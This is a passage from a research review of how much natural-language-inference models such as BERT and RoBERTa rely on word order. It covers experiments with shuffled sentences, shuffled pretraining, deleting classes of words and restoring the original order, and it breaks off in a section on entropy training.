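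Reversal changed slightly more answers than sorting did. The gap was larger on SNLI, where agreement was 75.1% for reversed hypotheses and 82.6% for sorted ones. One possible reason is that reversing a sentence puts the object before the verb and the subject after it, which could suggest the opposite roles, whereas sorting produces an order that suggests no roles.

One example shows that RoBERTa relies on more than exact word matching. The premise is "In reviewing this history, it's important to make some crucial distinctions", and the hypothesis is "Making certain distinctions is imperative in looking back on the past." RoBERTa answered "entailment" with 99% confidence. When the hypothesis was sorted alphabetically into "back certain distinctions imperative in is looking making on past the", it gave the same answer with 97% confidence.

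Only two of the hypothesis's eleven words, "distinctions" and "in", also occur in the premise. A model can still get this pair right without word order, but it has to connect "imperative" with "important" and "past" with "history", which takes more knowledge than counting shared words.

### Copying the premise's words

In the most direct test of lexical overlap, Gupta and colleagues replaced the original hypothesis with the premise's words in alphabetical order. For example, the premise "The doctor called the lawyer" would get the hypothesis "called doctor lawyer the the". Overlap is always 100%, and the original label no longer matters, so they counted how often the model answered "entailment" instead of measuring agreement.

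When both sentences in an MNLI pair contained the same words, RoBERTa answered "entailment" for 90.5% of pairs, with 98% confidence on average. The figure was the same for its larger version, 88.9% for BERT-large and 81.5% for BERT-base. Only about a third of normal MNLI pairs are entailments, so the copied words strongly affected the answer. On SNLI, RoBERTa answered "entailment" for 81.3% of the pairs, so even complete overlap did not always decide the label.

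This is what the overlap heuristic predicts, but a careful reader might give the same answer. Someone who sees a sentence followed by the same words in a strange order could guess that the second text was meant to repeat the first, and so answer "entailment", since every sentence entails itself. The test therefore can't distinguish a model that counts shared words from one that reconstructs the intended sentence. HANS and the subject-object swaps can make this distinction because their hypotheses are readable sentences.

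## Training models on shuffled sentences

Shuffling the training pairs but not the test pairs measures how much word order a model needs in training to do well on normal sentences. Models need very little for MNLI. RoBERTa-large loses about three points, and a smaller RoBERTa trained with almost no normal word order in either pretraining or fine-tuning still scores 80%.

People have drawn three different conclusions from results like these:

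- The benchmark doesn't need word order, because the words alone usually indicate the label.
- The model doesn't use word order, even on pairs where it would help.
- The model can't learn word order from the training it gets.

High scores after training on shuffled sentences support the conclusion that models have little need for word order on MNLI. They are weak evidence about whether a model can use word order, because a model with that ability may score well without using it.

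### Fine-tuning on shuffled pairs

In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha and colleagues shuffled the words of both sentences in every MNLI training pair. They kept the gold labels and made one shuffle per pair, so the amount of data stayed the same. The table gives accuracy on normal test pairs.

| Test set | RoBERTa, normal training | RoBERTa, shuffled training | BART, normal training | BART, shuffled training |
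|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI matched | 90.6% | 87.7% | 90.2% | 86.2% |
| SNLI | 88.3% | 87.3% | 88.8% | 85.9% |
| ANLI round 1 | 45.6% | 36.7% | 45.5% | 33.6% |
| ANLI round 2 | 27.1% | 27.9% | 31.6% | 29.3% |
| ANLI round 3 | 26.8% | 27.1% | 32.7% | 30.9% |

When trained on shuffled sentences, RoBERTa keeps 95% of its advantage over chance on MNLI but only about a quarter on the first round of ANLI, where BART keeps almost nothing. The models therefore learn something from normal word order in the MNLI training data, but it hardly improves their scores on MNLI's own test pairs. The later ANLI rounds are uninformative because both models score below chance whether they are trained on normal or shuffled sentences.

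Gupta and colleagues similarly trained RoBERTa-base on sentences shuffled to separate all neighboring words. Accuracy on normal MNLI pairs fell from 87.3% to 84.6%. They conclude that the models "do not use the right kind of evidence", which is a stronger claim than the result supports. A model can learn from shuffled pairs that "imperative" means roughly the same as "important", which is just as true in normal sentences. These models had also seen plenty of normal text in pretraining.

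### How far the words alone go on MNLI

Sinha and colleagues made a fuller comparison in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*. They pretrained one RoBERTa-base model on normal text and another on text with the words of each sentence shuffled. They fine-tuned each model separately on normal and shuffled MNLI, then tested the results on normal pairs and on 100 shuffles of each pair.

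| Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Accuracy on normal pairs | Accuracy on shuffled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 86.1% | 68.1% |
| Normal | Shuffled | 83.0% | 80.0% |
| Shuffled | Normal | 82.6% | 76.7% |
| Shuffled | Shuffled | 79.9% | 79.8% |

Fine-tuning a normally pretrained model on shuffled pairs raises its accuracy on shuffled test pairs from 68% to 80%. Most of the drop in accuracy from shuffling only the test pairs must therefore occur because the model wasn't trained on shuffled text, not because shuffling removes information it needs. The words alone are enough to classify about 80% of MNLI pairs correctly, rather than the two thirds suggested by the test-time results.

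Using normal word order in both pretraining and fine-tuning adds about six points, roughly three from each stage. After fine-tuning on shuffled sentences, the model with normal pretraining still scores three points higher on normal pairs than on shuffled ones, so it makes some use of word order. The model trained only on shuffled text has the same average score on normal and shuffled pairs.

*Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) similarly reports little or no drop in performance on GLUE tasks once a language model has inferred a likely order for the shuffled words.

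Other tasks depend more on word order. PAWS, a paraphrase dataset, contains many sentence pairs that share nearly all their words but differ in meaning because words are swapped. For a model with normal pretraining, fine-tuning on shuffled sentences lowers accuracy on unshuffled PAWS pairs from 94.5% to 72.0%, though the 72.0% score varies by about 14 points between runs.

Fine-tuning on shuffled sentences lowers the normally pretrained model's accuracy on RTE from 73.6% to 57.9%, but this drop probably overstates how much RTE depends on word order. The model with shuffled pretraining reaches 65.7% after the same fine-tuning. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a normally pretrained model represents shuffled and normal sentences very differently, so what it learns from one kind doesn't carry over to the other. That can't be the whole explanation, because the normally pretrained model scores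 only 59.1% even when the RTE test pairs are shuffled too. It may need more shuffled examples than RTE provides.

### Pretraining on shuffled n-grams

The main experiment in the same paper varied the pretraining text. Sinha and colleagues made four versions of a 16-gigabyte corpus of books and Wikipedia, shuffling single words in one and blocks of two, three or four words in the others. They shuffled each sentence once, and no words moved between sentences. They then pretrained a RoBERTa-base model on each version and fine-tuned it on unshuffled task data.

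Several controls removed more than the order within sentences:

- In one, they joined sentences into passages of up to 512 tokens and shuffled all the words of a passage together.
- In another, they replaced the text with words and names drawn at random according to their frequency, so that words from the same sentence no longer occurred together.
- A third kept the normal text but removed the position vectors, in fine-tuning as well.
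- The last skipped pretraining.

| Pretraining | MNLI | QNLI | RTE | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal text | 86.1% | 92.5% | 73.6% | 94.5% |
| Blocks of 4 words | 83.8% | 91.7% | 70.9% | 94.3% |
| Blocks of 3 words | 83.8% | 91.6% | 69.8% | 94.0% |
| Blocks of 2 words | 83.5% | 90.5% | 70.0% | 93.5% |
| Single words | 82.6% | 89.1% | 68.5% | 89.7% |
| Words shuffled across a passage | 77.6% | 85.0% | 56.1% | 77.3% |
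| Words drawn by frequency | 71.9% | 66.9% | 53.7% | 58.6% |
| No position vectors | 63.4% | 77.6% | 54.8% | 57.2% |
| No pretraining | 65.7% | 62.2% | 53.0% | 56.6% |

Normal pretraining raises MNLI accuracy by about 20 points over no pretraining, and pretraining on shuffled single words provides 17 of those points. Most of the benefit for MNLI therefore comes from learning which words occur together. Shuffling longer blocks of words instead helps only a little on MNLI, and blocks of four still leave accuracy more than two points below normal pretraining. On PAWS, blocks of two recover most of the loss from shuffling single words.

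The model without position vectors does much worse than the one pretrained on shuffled passages, although both can learn only which words share a passage during pretraining. Part of the reason is probably that, without position vectors, all the hidden tokens in a passage look identical to the model, so it has to make the same prediction for each of them. It also can't learn word order during fine-tuning.

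Shuffled pretraining harms language modeling far more than it harms MNLI scores. Perplexity on normal Wikipedia text was 4.6 after normal pretraining and 112 after pretraining on text whose words had been shuffled individually. A perplexity of 112 means that guessing a hidden word is roughly as hard as choosing among 112 equally likely words. On one test of choosing between singular and plural verbs, where chance is 50%, accuracy fell from 91% to 59%. A model can evidently do well on MNLI while handling English grammar poorly.

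Sinha and colleagues conclude that pretraining works largely because models learn statistics about which words occur together, and much less because they learn syntax. They suggest that the losses are small either because the tasks barely require word order or because the models learn what they need during fine-tuning, and they find some evidence for both.

PAWS provides the clearest evidence that models learn word order during fine-tuning. The model pretrained on shuffled single words scores 89.7% after normal fine-tuning but only 73.3% after shuffled fine-tuning. It must have learned a good deal about order from the normal PAWS examples, so shuffled pretraining does not prevent a model from learning order.

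Learning word order this late takes data, however. In a test with up to 10,000 examples per task, the normally pretrained models always learned more efficiently. Their advantage was large on RTE, PAWS and CoLA, the grammaticality task. MNLI has nearly 400,000 training pairs, which gives a model plenty of opportunity to catch up.

### Order information left in shuffled text

Another possible explanation is that shuffling preserves some useful information about word order. *Word Order and World Knowledge* (2024) lists this alongside the other two, after finding only slight differences on an analogy test between models trained on normal and shuffled text.

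Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, identified three ways this can happen:

- **Word fragments.** Sinha and colleagues shuffled whole words before RoBERTa's preprocessing split the rarer ones into pieces. The pieces of a word stayed together in the right order, which can teach a model that neighboring positions belong together.
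- **Chance survivals.** Shuffling a short sentence often leaves some of its original neighbors side by side.
- **Sentence length.** Some words are more common in short sentences, so they tend to stand near a sentence boundary even after shuffling.

To test these explanations, the researchers trained much smaller models on 100,000 sentences and examined the position vectors. In a model that has learned about distance, the vectors of nearby positions resemble one another in a regular way. This pattern appeared when the researchers shuffled whole words and, more weakly, when they shuffled the pieces of words. It disappeared when they drew every word at random from the whole corpus, and returned when they drew the words of short and long sentences from different frequency lists. A model can therefore learn something about position from sentence length alone.

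Another test used the original large models without fine-tuning. A simple classifier received a model's final vectors for two words from a normal sentence and had to predict which word came first. With 10,000 training examples, it was right 80% of the time for the normal model, 72% for the model pretrained on shuffled single words, and 50% for the model without position vectors.

This shows that the shuffled model preserves information about word positions that fine-tuning can use, but not that the model knows English word order. The normal sentence and its position vectors supplied the order.

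The leaks help explain why position vectors are useful even in shuffled pretraining. They also mean that none of these models was trained entirely without word order information. But Ravishankar and colleagues did not fine-tune their small models, so nobody knows how many points the leaks add to MNLI accuracy. The leaked information is also mostly about which positions are close together, and a model would not learn from it that English subjects usually come before their verbs.

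### Tasks that suffer more

Ravishankar and colleagues then fine-tuned the large models on eight harder tasks. On six of them, the model pretrained on shuffled single words did noticeably worse than the normal one, by 8.1 points on average, compared with 3.3 on GLUE. The table shows four of those six tasks and, in the last row, one on which the two models scored about the same.

| Task | Normal text | Blocks of 4 words | Single words | No position vectors |
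|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCoRD: fill in a missing name (F1 score) | 73.5 | 64.6 | 61.1 | 23.8 |
| Winograd schemas: find what a pronoun refers to | 73.5% | 65.3% | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| WinoGrande: a larger set of similar problems | 62.9% | 59.5% | 55.7% | 52.7% |
| CommitmentBank: inference about embedded clauses | 87.4% | 87.1% | 82.5% | 75.0% |
| COPA: choose a cause or effect | 61.6% | 60.8% | 59.7% | 55.6% |

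A typical Winograd sentence is "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him." To work out that "he" is Sid, a reader has to know who explained the theory to whom, which is unclear without the word order. On these problems, the model pretrained on shuffled single words does no better than the one without position vectors.

CommitmentBank is the closest of these tasks to MNLI. The task is to decide whether a speaker is committed to the truth of a clause under a word like "not" or "if", so it matters what the negation applies to. The loss in performance nearly disappears when shuffling keeps blocks of four words intact, which suggests that order within short phrases is enough for most of its pairs. The dataset is very small, though, so the differences are uncertain.

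WinoGrande and ReCoRD also had filters to remove items that a model could solve from superficial cues. The larger drops in performance on these datasets support the view that the small drops on GLUE are due to the tasks themselves.

The paper's claim that fine-tuning often cannot supply the missing order information is too strong. These models did not learn enough from these particular training sets, but PAWS shows that fine-tuning can teach a great deal about order. Some of the loss may also have little to do with order in the task itself, because shuffled pretraining produces a worse language model, which could represent the meanings of phrases less accurately.

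### Deleting whole classes of words

Word order seems to contribute only a few points on MNLI. Deleting words can show how much the words themselves contribute. In *NLI Data Sanity Check*, Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021) deleted whole classes of words from MNLI, such as all nouns or all verbs, to test the dataset. If a model still predicts the correct label when the sentences make no sense, the dataset probably contains cues that reveal it. BERT-base scored 83.7% on the intact data.

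| Deleted words | From training pairs only | From test pairs only | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiners, such as "the" | 83.2% | 79.3% | 81.3% |
| Verbs | 81.4% | 74.0% | 76.3% |
| Adverbs | 80.2% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Nouns | 80.7% | 69.8% | 73.4% |
| All except nouns and verbs | 71.1% | 52.9% | 61.3% |

Deleting nouns from the training pairs lowers accuracy by only three points, about as much as shuffling the words in those pairs. Deleting adverbs lowers it slightly more, although MNLI has 4.5 times as many nouns as adverbs. A likely reason is that taggers usually label "not" as an adverb, so deleting adverbs removes many of the negations that point to contradiction.

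Some of the remaining accuracy comes from meaning left in the altered sentences rather than from flaws in the dataset. In one example, the premise becomes "To be sure, not all are" and the hypothesis becomes "Every single is a". BERT correctly answered "contradiction", and many people would too, because "not all" conflicts with "every single" whatever the missing nouns are.

ANLI is a much better test. RoBERTa-large, trained on ANLI and other datasets, scored 73.8% on the first round, and deleting the nouns from the test pairs lowered this to 43.7%. The model kept about a quarter of its advantage over chance, compared with nearly three quarters for BERT on MNLI. The comparison is inexact because the models differ, but the gap is large. Shuffling single words lowered RoBERTa-large's score even more, to 35.5%. Talman and colleagues recommend both deletion and shuffling as routine checks for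 new inference datasets, along with training on hypotheses alone and swapping the premise and hypothesis.

*How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?* (Talman, Apidianaki et al., 2022) tested on a paraphrase dataset whether models could be filling in the missing words. When all the other nouns were deleted, RoBERTa-base guessed a missing noun correctly 15% of the time, compared with 34% when the rest of the sentence was intact. Guessing can therefore explain only part of the accuracy that remains after words are deleted.

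The same paper reports that deleting nouns from the RTE training pairs lowered accuracy from 70.0% to 47.3%. The lower figure equals the share of non-entailed pairs in the test data (131 of 277), so the model most likely answered "not entailment" every time. Fine-tuning probably failed, in which case the drop doesn't show that RTE depends heavily on nouns.

### Degrees of shuffling in ten languages

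Work from 2026 replaces the choice between normal and shuffled text with a continuous scale. Mayer Martins, Jumelet and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Shapes Cross-Lingual Variation of Word-Order Learnability in Language Models*, trained small language models from scratch on European Parliament speeches in ten languages. They chose each new order π with probability

P(π) = e^(−θ d(π)) / Z

Here d is the number of swaps between neighboring words needed to restore the original order, θ sets how strongly the original order is preferred, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. For example, "robot the paints cat the" is two swaps away from "the robot paints the cat", so at θ = 1 it is e⁻² ≈ 0.14 times as likely as the original. At θ = 0 all orders are equally likely, and strongly negative values of θ reverse the sentence.

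They drew one order for each sentence length and applied it to every sentence of that length. The shuffled text is therefore almost as predictable in principle as the original, because anyone who knows the orders can undo the shuffling. Sinha and colleagues' program also reused one order for all sentences of a given length. This worried them, so they retrained a model with more varied shuffles, and its MNLI score hardly changed (82.9% instead of 82.6%).

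The 2026 models predict each word from the preceding ones, and the researchers measured surprisal, which is higher when the next word is harder to predict. In every language, surprisal rose as the order became less regular and peaked near θ = 0. Reversing the sentences had little effect. The models can therefore learn an unnatural order about as well as a natural one if it is consistent, but they have trouble with an irregular one. Some of that trouble is unavoidable because the reordering depends on the sentence's length, which can't be determined from the preceding words alone.

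As a group, languages with free word order, such as Czech and Finnish, were no more robust to shuffling than languages with stricter word order, such as English. Vocabulary statistics, such as how much of the text the most common words cover, predicted the differences between languages much better than freedom of word order did.

Mayer Martins and colleagues also found that shuffling word fragments raised surprisal more than shuffling whole words, especially in languages with more fragments per word. This supports Ravishankar and colleagues' point that intact words give a model useful local order. Inference accuracy might not fall as much, since shuffled pretraining in English hurt word prediction far more than MNLI accuracy.

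## Whether models restore the original order

Models may score highly on shuffled pairs because the words alone often indicate the label. Another possible explanation is that the model roughly reconstructs the original sentence from the words and bases its prediction on that. It would then be right for a good reason, like a reader who sees "apple the ate child the" and understands that a child ate an apple.

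The words of most short sentences contain enough information to restore their original order. The evidence that models use this information is much weaker, and BERT seems to use it only partly.

### When the words determine the order

"The child ate the apple" and "The apple ate the child" are both grammatical, but only the first is plausible. "The doctor paid the actor" and "The actor paid the doctor" are about equally plausible. Sentences like the last two are reversible, meaning that they still make sense when the subject and object trade places.

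Since a free shuffle leaves no trace of the original order, the best possible guess depends only on how common each order is in ordinary text:

P(s | words) = P(s) / Σ P(s′)

Here P(s) is the probability of sentence s in ordinary text, and the sum runs over all orders of the same words. If "The child ate the apple" is 1,000 times as common as "The apple ate the child", and we ignore all other orders, the first sentence was the original with probability 1,000/1,001, or 99.9%. For the doctor and the actor, as for Jon and Bob, each order has a probability of about 50%, so the original order can't be recovered from the words alone.

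In most ordinary clauses, as in the one about the apple, people can tell who did what from the words alone, without their order. In *Experimentally measuring the redundancy of grammatical cues in transitive clauses*, Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues (2022) took verbs with their subjects and objects from real English and Russian text and removed the grammatical endings. They showed 484 people these verbs, each with its two nouns in random order, and asked which noun was the doer. People were right about 89% of the time in English and 87% in Russian.

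The researchers conclude that speakers need word order or case endings to convey who did what in at most 10–15% of clauses. That limit may be too low, because people guess right half the time even when the words themselves don't show who did what. If all the wrong answers in English came from such guesses, the words were not enough in about 22% of clauses. On the other hand, participants saw only three words, and the rest of the sentence would often have helped.

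HANS consists largely of sentences about people, such as doctors and lawyers, who could plausibly swap roles. Ordinary test data has fewer such sentences, so it is less likely to expose a model that confuses the roles.

The words of a longer sentence can be arranged in more plausible ways. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* describes a program that searches for the order to which GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, assigns the highest probability. It starts from a random order, cuts the text in up to five places, rearranges the pieces, and keeps changes that raise the probability. On Wikipedia sentences of five to nine words, the results were close to the originals, but the similarity fell steadily with length. The program turned a sentence about Mao Zedong's essay developing a thesis by Marx and Lenin into one about Marx and Lenin's essay developing Mao's thesis.

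Other reorderings are harmless. A model that Chen and colleagues trained to unscramble text turned "Germany is the powerhouse of the EU" into "the powerhouse of the EU is Germany".

### Which shuffles models accept

In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha and colleagues speculate that models may be "(perhaps noisily) reconstructing the original sentence" from information about each word's usual neighbors. To investigate, they looked for properties of the shuffles for which models predict the gold label.

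They first measured how many pairs of neighboring words survive, using a score called BLEU-2. In its usual form, for two texts of equal length, it is

BLEU-2 = √(p₁ × p₂)

where p₁ is the share of the shuffled sentence's words that occur in the original, and p₂ is the share of its neighboring pairs that do. Shuffling keeps every word, so p₁ is always 1. An eight-word sentence has seven neighboring pairs, and if one survives, the score is √(1/7), or about 0.38.

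Acceptance rose with the score, so surviving phrases help. But the transformers still accepted 66% of the shuffles in the lowest range (0 to 0.15), where hardly any pairs survive. That is twice the rate expected from guessing, so surviving phrases can't be the main reason for the high acceptance rates.

This result fits both explanations. A bag-of-words model needs no surviving pairs, and neither does a reader who can tell that children eat apples.

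The second measure looks at parts of speech, such as noun, verb and determiner (words like "the"). It works as follows:

1. For each word, find the parts of speech that most often occur near it in the training data.
2. Find the most common parts of speech near the same word in the sentence being tested.
3. Calculate the share of the first list that is also in the second.
4. Average this share over all the words in the sentence.
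5. Divide the shuffled sentence's average by the original's.

Suppose the most common immediate neighbors of "paid" in the training data are nouns and determiners. In "The doctor paid the actor", its neighbors are "doctor" and "the", so both types are present and the word scores 1. In "the the actor paid doctor", both neighbors are nouns, so it scores 1/2. A final ratio near 1 means that the words' neighbors are about as typical in the shuffled sentence as in the original.

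Acceptance rose with this ratio for RoBERTa, BART and DistilBERT, but stayed level or fell for the three older models. The transformers evidently respond to local grammatical patterns in shuffled text, which a pure bag-of-words model could not do.

That falls well short of restoring the sentence. "The actor paid the doctor" has the same sequence of parts of speech as "The doctor paid the actor" and would get nearly the same score, although it reverses who paid whom. Shuffles that put words in typical surroundings also look more like the training data, so they may just disrupt the model less. Sinha and colleagues write that these results need further verification.

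### What happens when another model restores the order

If BERT already restored the order internally, it would gain little from having another model do so first. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* tests this by fine-tuning BERT-base on normal sentences and comparing its accuracy on normal text, shuffled text, and shuffled text that the researchers' program had put back into a likely order. The accuracies are averages over 32 training runs, and the last column is calculated from them.

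| Task | Normal order | Words shuffled | Reordered with GPT-2 | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.7% | 65.5% | 79.4% | 76% |
| QNLI | 90.7% | 74.8% | 86.4% | 73% |
| RTE | 64.8% | 56.5% | 64.8% | 100% |

Reordering the shuffled words recovers about three quarters of the performance BERT loses on MNLI, even though the program reorders each sentence without seeing the label or the other sentence. The shuffled words therefore still contain most of the information that BERT loses, but BERT can't extract all of it on its own. This is probably the best evidence that BERT doesn't fully restore the order.

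A model may not have to restore the original order to get these points back. RoBERTa-base made a similar gain on shuffled MNLI pairs after fine-tuning on shuffled pairs, and it did just as well when its pretraining text was shuffled too. BERT may benefit from reordered sentences partly because they look more like its training data.

Chen and colleagues' finding that RoBERTa keeps its answer more often when the original order is easier to recover also seems to support the idea that models restore that order. To measure how recoverable an order is, they trained T5, a Google language model, to unscramble 100,000 Wikipedia sentences, each shuffled in six ways. They then checked T5 on two sets of 1,000 artificial sentences. It restored 94.8% of sentences like "Sam throws the rock", where the words determine the roles, but only 50.6% of reversible sentences like "Sam beats John". This is almost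 exactly what the formula above predicts.

They then scored how recoverable each test sentence was:

score = log₂ [q(s | t) / p(s)]

Here q(s | t) is the probability the unscrambling model assigns to the original sentence s given the shuffled version t, and p(s) is the probability a language model assigns to s without the shuffled words as input. A high score means the words make the original much easier to predict.

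Across seven tasks, the estimated effect of this score on whether RoBERTa kept its answer was 1.87, with an interval from −0.09 to 3.67. Chen and colleagues call the effect significant, but the interval just includes zero. Even a clear correlation would not show that RoBERTa restores the original order, because sentences with an obvious order may also have labels that can be predicted from their words alone. The analysis controlled for sentence length but not for this.

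### Signs of restoration inside the models

A model that restored a sentence should represent it internally much as it represents the original. Three studies suggest that this doesn't happen automatically.

In the classifier experiment in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, the later layers of BERT and GPT-2 reflected the nouns' actual roles in intact sentences such as "The onion chopped the chef", so both models use word order when they have it. After mild scrambling, the classifier still worked only on nouns in typical roles. We would expect this if the model restored the most plausible sentence, but also if the vector for "chef" suggested a subject in any context.

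In *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity*, Feldman, Barak and Peng (2026) hid one word in each sentence and had multilingual versions of BERT and RoBERTa predict it. When they shuffled the English sentences, accuracy fell from 21.9% to 1.6% for BERT and from 30.3% to 0.6% for RoBERTa. It also fell to about 1% in Russian, although Russian case endings still mark many grammatical roles after shuffling. A model that had restored the original order should have done much better. However, a missing word makes restoration harder, and the researchers had not fine-tuned the models for any task.

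*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models (2026)* measured how similarly two models represent the same set of sentences. The similarity score was 0.47 when both models received the original sentences, 0.44 when one received paraphrases instead, and 0.22 when one received scrambled sentences. In the first layer, the scrambled sentences matched the originals better than the paraphrases did. In deeper layers, the paraphrases moved closer to the originals, and their lead over the scrambled sentences grew through the middle of the network.

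These models don't seem to restore the original order just by reading the text, though they may be able to when a task requires it. If they had restored it, they would have treated the scrambled sentences more like paraphrases.

### Asking large language models to unscramble text

The best-known result on unscrambling comes from *Unnatural Error Correction* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues, 2023), which scrambled the letters inside each word and asked models to recover the sentence. GPT-4 removed 95% of the differences from the original, measured in single-letter edits, even when every letter could move. But the words stayed in order, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4 can restore word order. *Word Form Matters* (2025) finds that large language models recover such words mainly from their letters and much less from context, which makes the ability even less relevant to shuffled sentences.

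Two studies from 2026 involve order. In Kang and colleagues' test with four-character expressions, large language models often explained a scrambled expression correctly but failed to put its characters in the right order. But these expressions are like idioms, so a model may recognize one from its characters without working out how they combine.

In *Language Re-generation*, Mohammadi, Frank and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2 models to restore the word order of fully shuffled English sentences. The models reproduced about 23% of sentences exactly in a test set that averaged 12 words per sentence, but only 1% in one that averaged 47. On the longer sentences, the distances between grammatically related words in the output were close to those in normal English, but few of the grammatical relations matched those in the original sentences.

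MNLI premises fall between these two test sets in length. Current models would probably do far better, since the researchers chose models that had not been pretrained on normal English.

Researchers have tested large language models on shuffled NLI pairs, most recently Talman and Chatzikyriakidis in November 2026. Their study measured how much accuracy survives shuffling, which doesn't show how the models reached their answers. No published study seems to have had the same model both label shuffled NLI pairs and reconstruct the original sentences. This gap matters most for reasoning models, which could write out a likely original before choosing a label.

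### Shuffled reasoning

Two other studies from 2026 shuffle the reasoning that a model writes before answering a question. Both show how much information current models can extract from disordered text, though neither is an NLI test.

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, collected reasoning on 30 competition math problems from AIME 2025, with ten attempts per problem. They shuffled the reasoning, added "Thus, the answer is", and had the same model complete the sentence. In one version they shuffled whole words across the entire text, and in another, tokens, which are often fragments of words. The table gives the share of correct answers.

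| Model | Original reasoning | Words shuffled | Tokens shuffled | Words replaced at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 78.0% | 77.7% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.3% | 62.2% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.7% | 89.7% | 16.3% | 2.7% |

The abstract reports that word shuffling "retains 62%–89% accuracy". These figures are the accuracies after shuffling, not shares of the original accuracy. GPT-OSS kept 68% of its original accuracy, and the other two models kept essentially all of it.

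The models probably didn't need to restore the original order of the reasoning to answer correctly, because the final answer was usually still in the shuffled text. Even without shuffling, masking the answer in the reasoning lowered GPT-OSS's accuracy from 91.3% to 73.3%. Word shuffling did much more damage on programming problems, where the answer is a whole program and can't be picked out as a single number. It lowered OLMo's accuracy from 55.9% to 0.3% and DeepSeek's from 63.5% to 27.2%.

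Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, shuffled n-grams in a model's reasoning. They tested eight combinations of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models, where one model wrote the reasoning and the same or another model answered. The table shows results for one combination on MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions from many subjects, and on difficult math problems.

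| Reasoning provided | MMLU-Pro | MATH-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| Blocks of 1 word | 69.6% | 36.8% |
| Blocks of 2 words | 75.9% | 49.5% |
| Blocks of 3 words | 78.3% | 57.3% |
| Blocks of 5 words | 81.3% | 65.7% |
| Blocks of 8 words | 83.1% | 70.2% |
| Whole sentences shuffled | 83.5% | 70.8% |
| Original order | 84.2% | 72.3% |

Shuffling blocks of three words recovers about 60% of the difference between shuffling single words and shuffling whole sentences. Copying the answer can't explain much of this, since removing the sentences that stated the answer made little or no difference on the multiple-choice questions.

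The answering model restores the text only partially at best. The length of the blocks matters a great deal up to about five words, but it would hardly matter if the model could fully restore the text. Wang and Wei think the model mostly picks up useful combinations of nearby words rather than reconstructing the argument.

A control experiment also shuffled the question itself, and the model then needed much longer blocks to recover. This control is closer to NLI than the main experiment, because the model has to understand the statement or question in the shuffled text. Reasoning that someone else has worked out contains many partial conclusions that are useful on their own.

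### How to tell the explanations apart

Reversible sentences offer the clearest test. The table compares a model that follows the lexical-overlap heuristic with one that restores the premise's original word order. In each case, the premise is shuffled and the hypothesis is intact.

| Words of the premise | Hypothesis | Overlap heuristic | Restoration |
|---|---|---|---|
| the, the, child, apple, ate | The child ate the apple. | entailment | entailment |
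| the, the, child, apple, ate | The apple ate the child. | entailment | not entailment |
| the, the, doctor, actor, paid | The doctor paid the actor. | entailment | uncertain |
| the, the, doctor, actor, paid | The actor paid the doctor. | entailment | uncertain |

The first row, which resembles most of MNLI, can't distinguish the two. The second can, but a model might also reject that hypothesis without using the premise, because apples don't eat children. Testing the same model on the hypothesis alone would show whether it does.

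A model that confidently answered "entailment" in both of the last two rows would look as if it relied on overlap, but it may instead have used the intact hypothesis to infer the premise's original order. Someone who reads "The doctor paid the actor" next to the same words shuffled may likewise assume that the premise once read the same way. GPT-4o's score on HANS is a reason to take this possibility seriously for newer models.

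To test whether a model restores the original order, researchers could have it label each shuffled pair and, in a separate run, reconstruct the original sentences. Higher label accuracy on correctly reconstructed pairs would be weak evidence, because sentences that are easy to reconstruct are probably also easier to label. Reconstruction errors that change the correct label would be more informative. If the original sentence is "The doctor paid the actor" and the model reconstructs it as "The actor paid the doctor", a model that relies on restoration should give the label that fits its own version, even though the gold label is different.

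## Training models to reject shuffled pairs

A model that can't reliably restore the original word order could at least detect shuffled input and reject it. Between 2020 and 2023, four groups trained BERT or RoBERTa to do this, or at least to be more sensitive to shuffling. The most thorough method rejects about 94% or more of shuffled pairs and only about 1% of normal ones. It helps much less with grammatical sentences in which word order determines the answer, such as those in HANS.

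### Entropy training

In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha and colleagues tried to make RoBERTa unsure about shuffled pairs. They fine-tuned it on MNLI as usual, but added one shuffled version of each training pair. Training rewarded the model for giving the gold label a high probability on the normal pair and for spreading its probability evenly over the three labels on the shuffled one. The quantity to minimize is

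L = −Σ ln p(gold label | normal pair) − λ Σ H(shuffled pair)

Here H is the entropy of the three label probabilities, which is highest when they are equal. The weight λ sets how much the shuffled pairs count and was 1 in this experiment.

Suppose the model gives the gold label a probability of 90% on a normal pair, which adds 0.11 to the loss. If it gives the three labels probabilities of 95%, 3% and 2% on the shuffled version, the entropy is 0.23 and the total loss is 0.11 − 0.23 = −0.12. If it gives them equal probabilities instead, the entropy is 1.10 and the total loss falls to 0.11 − 1.10 = −0.99.

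The formula printed in the paper has both signs the wrong way round. Minimizing it would push the gold label's probability toward zero on normal pairs and make the model certain about shuffled ones. Changing "minimize" to "maximize" fixes both problems, so this is almost certainly a misprint. The results show that the program did what the text describes:

| Test set | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, entropy training | Pairs with any accepted shuffle, ordinary training | Pairs with any accepted shuffle, entropy training |
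|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI matched | 90.5% | 90.8% | 98.4% | 32.8% |
| SNLI test | 88.2% | 88.8% | 98.3% | 32.9% |
| ANLI round 1 | 45.6% | 47.0% | 89.0% | 33.3% |
| ANLI round 2 | 27.1% | 25.8% | 88.0% | 33.3% |
| ANLI round 3 | 26.8% | 24.3% | 89.2% | 33.4% |

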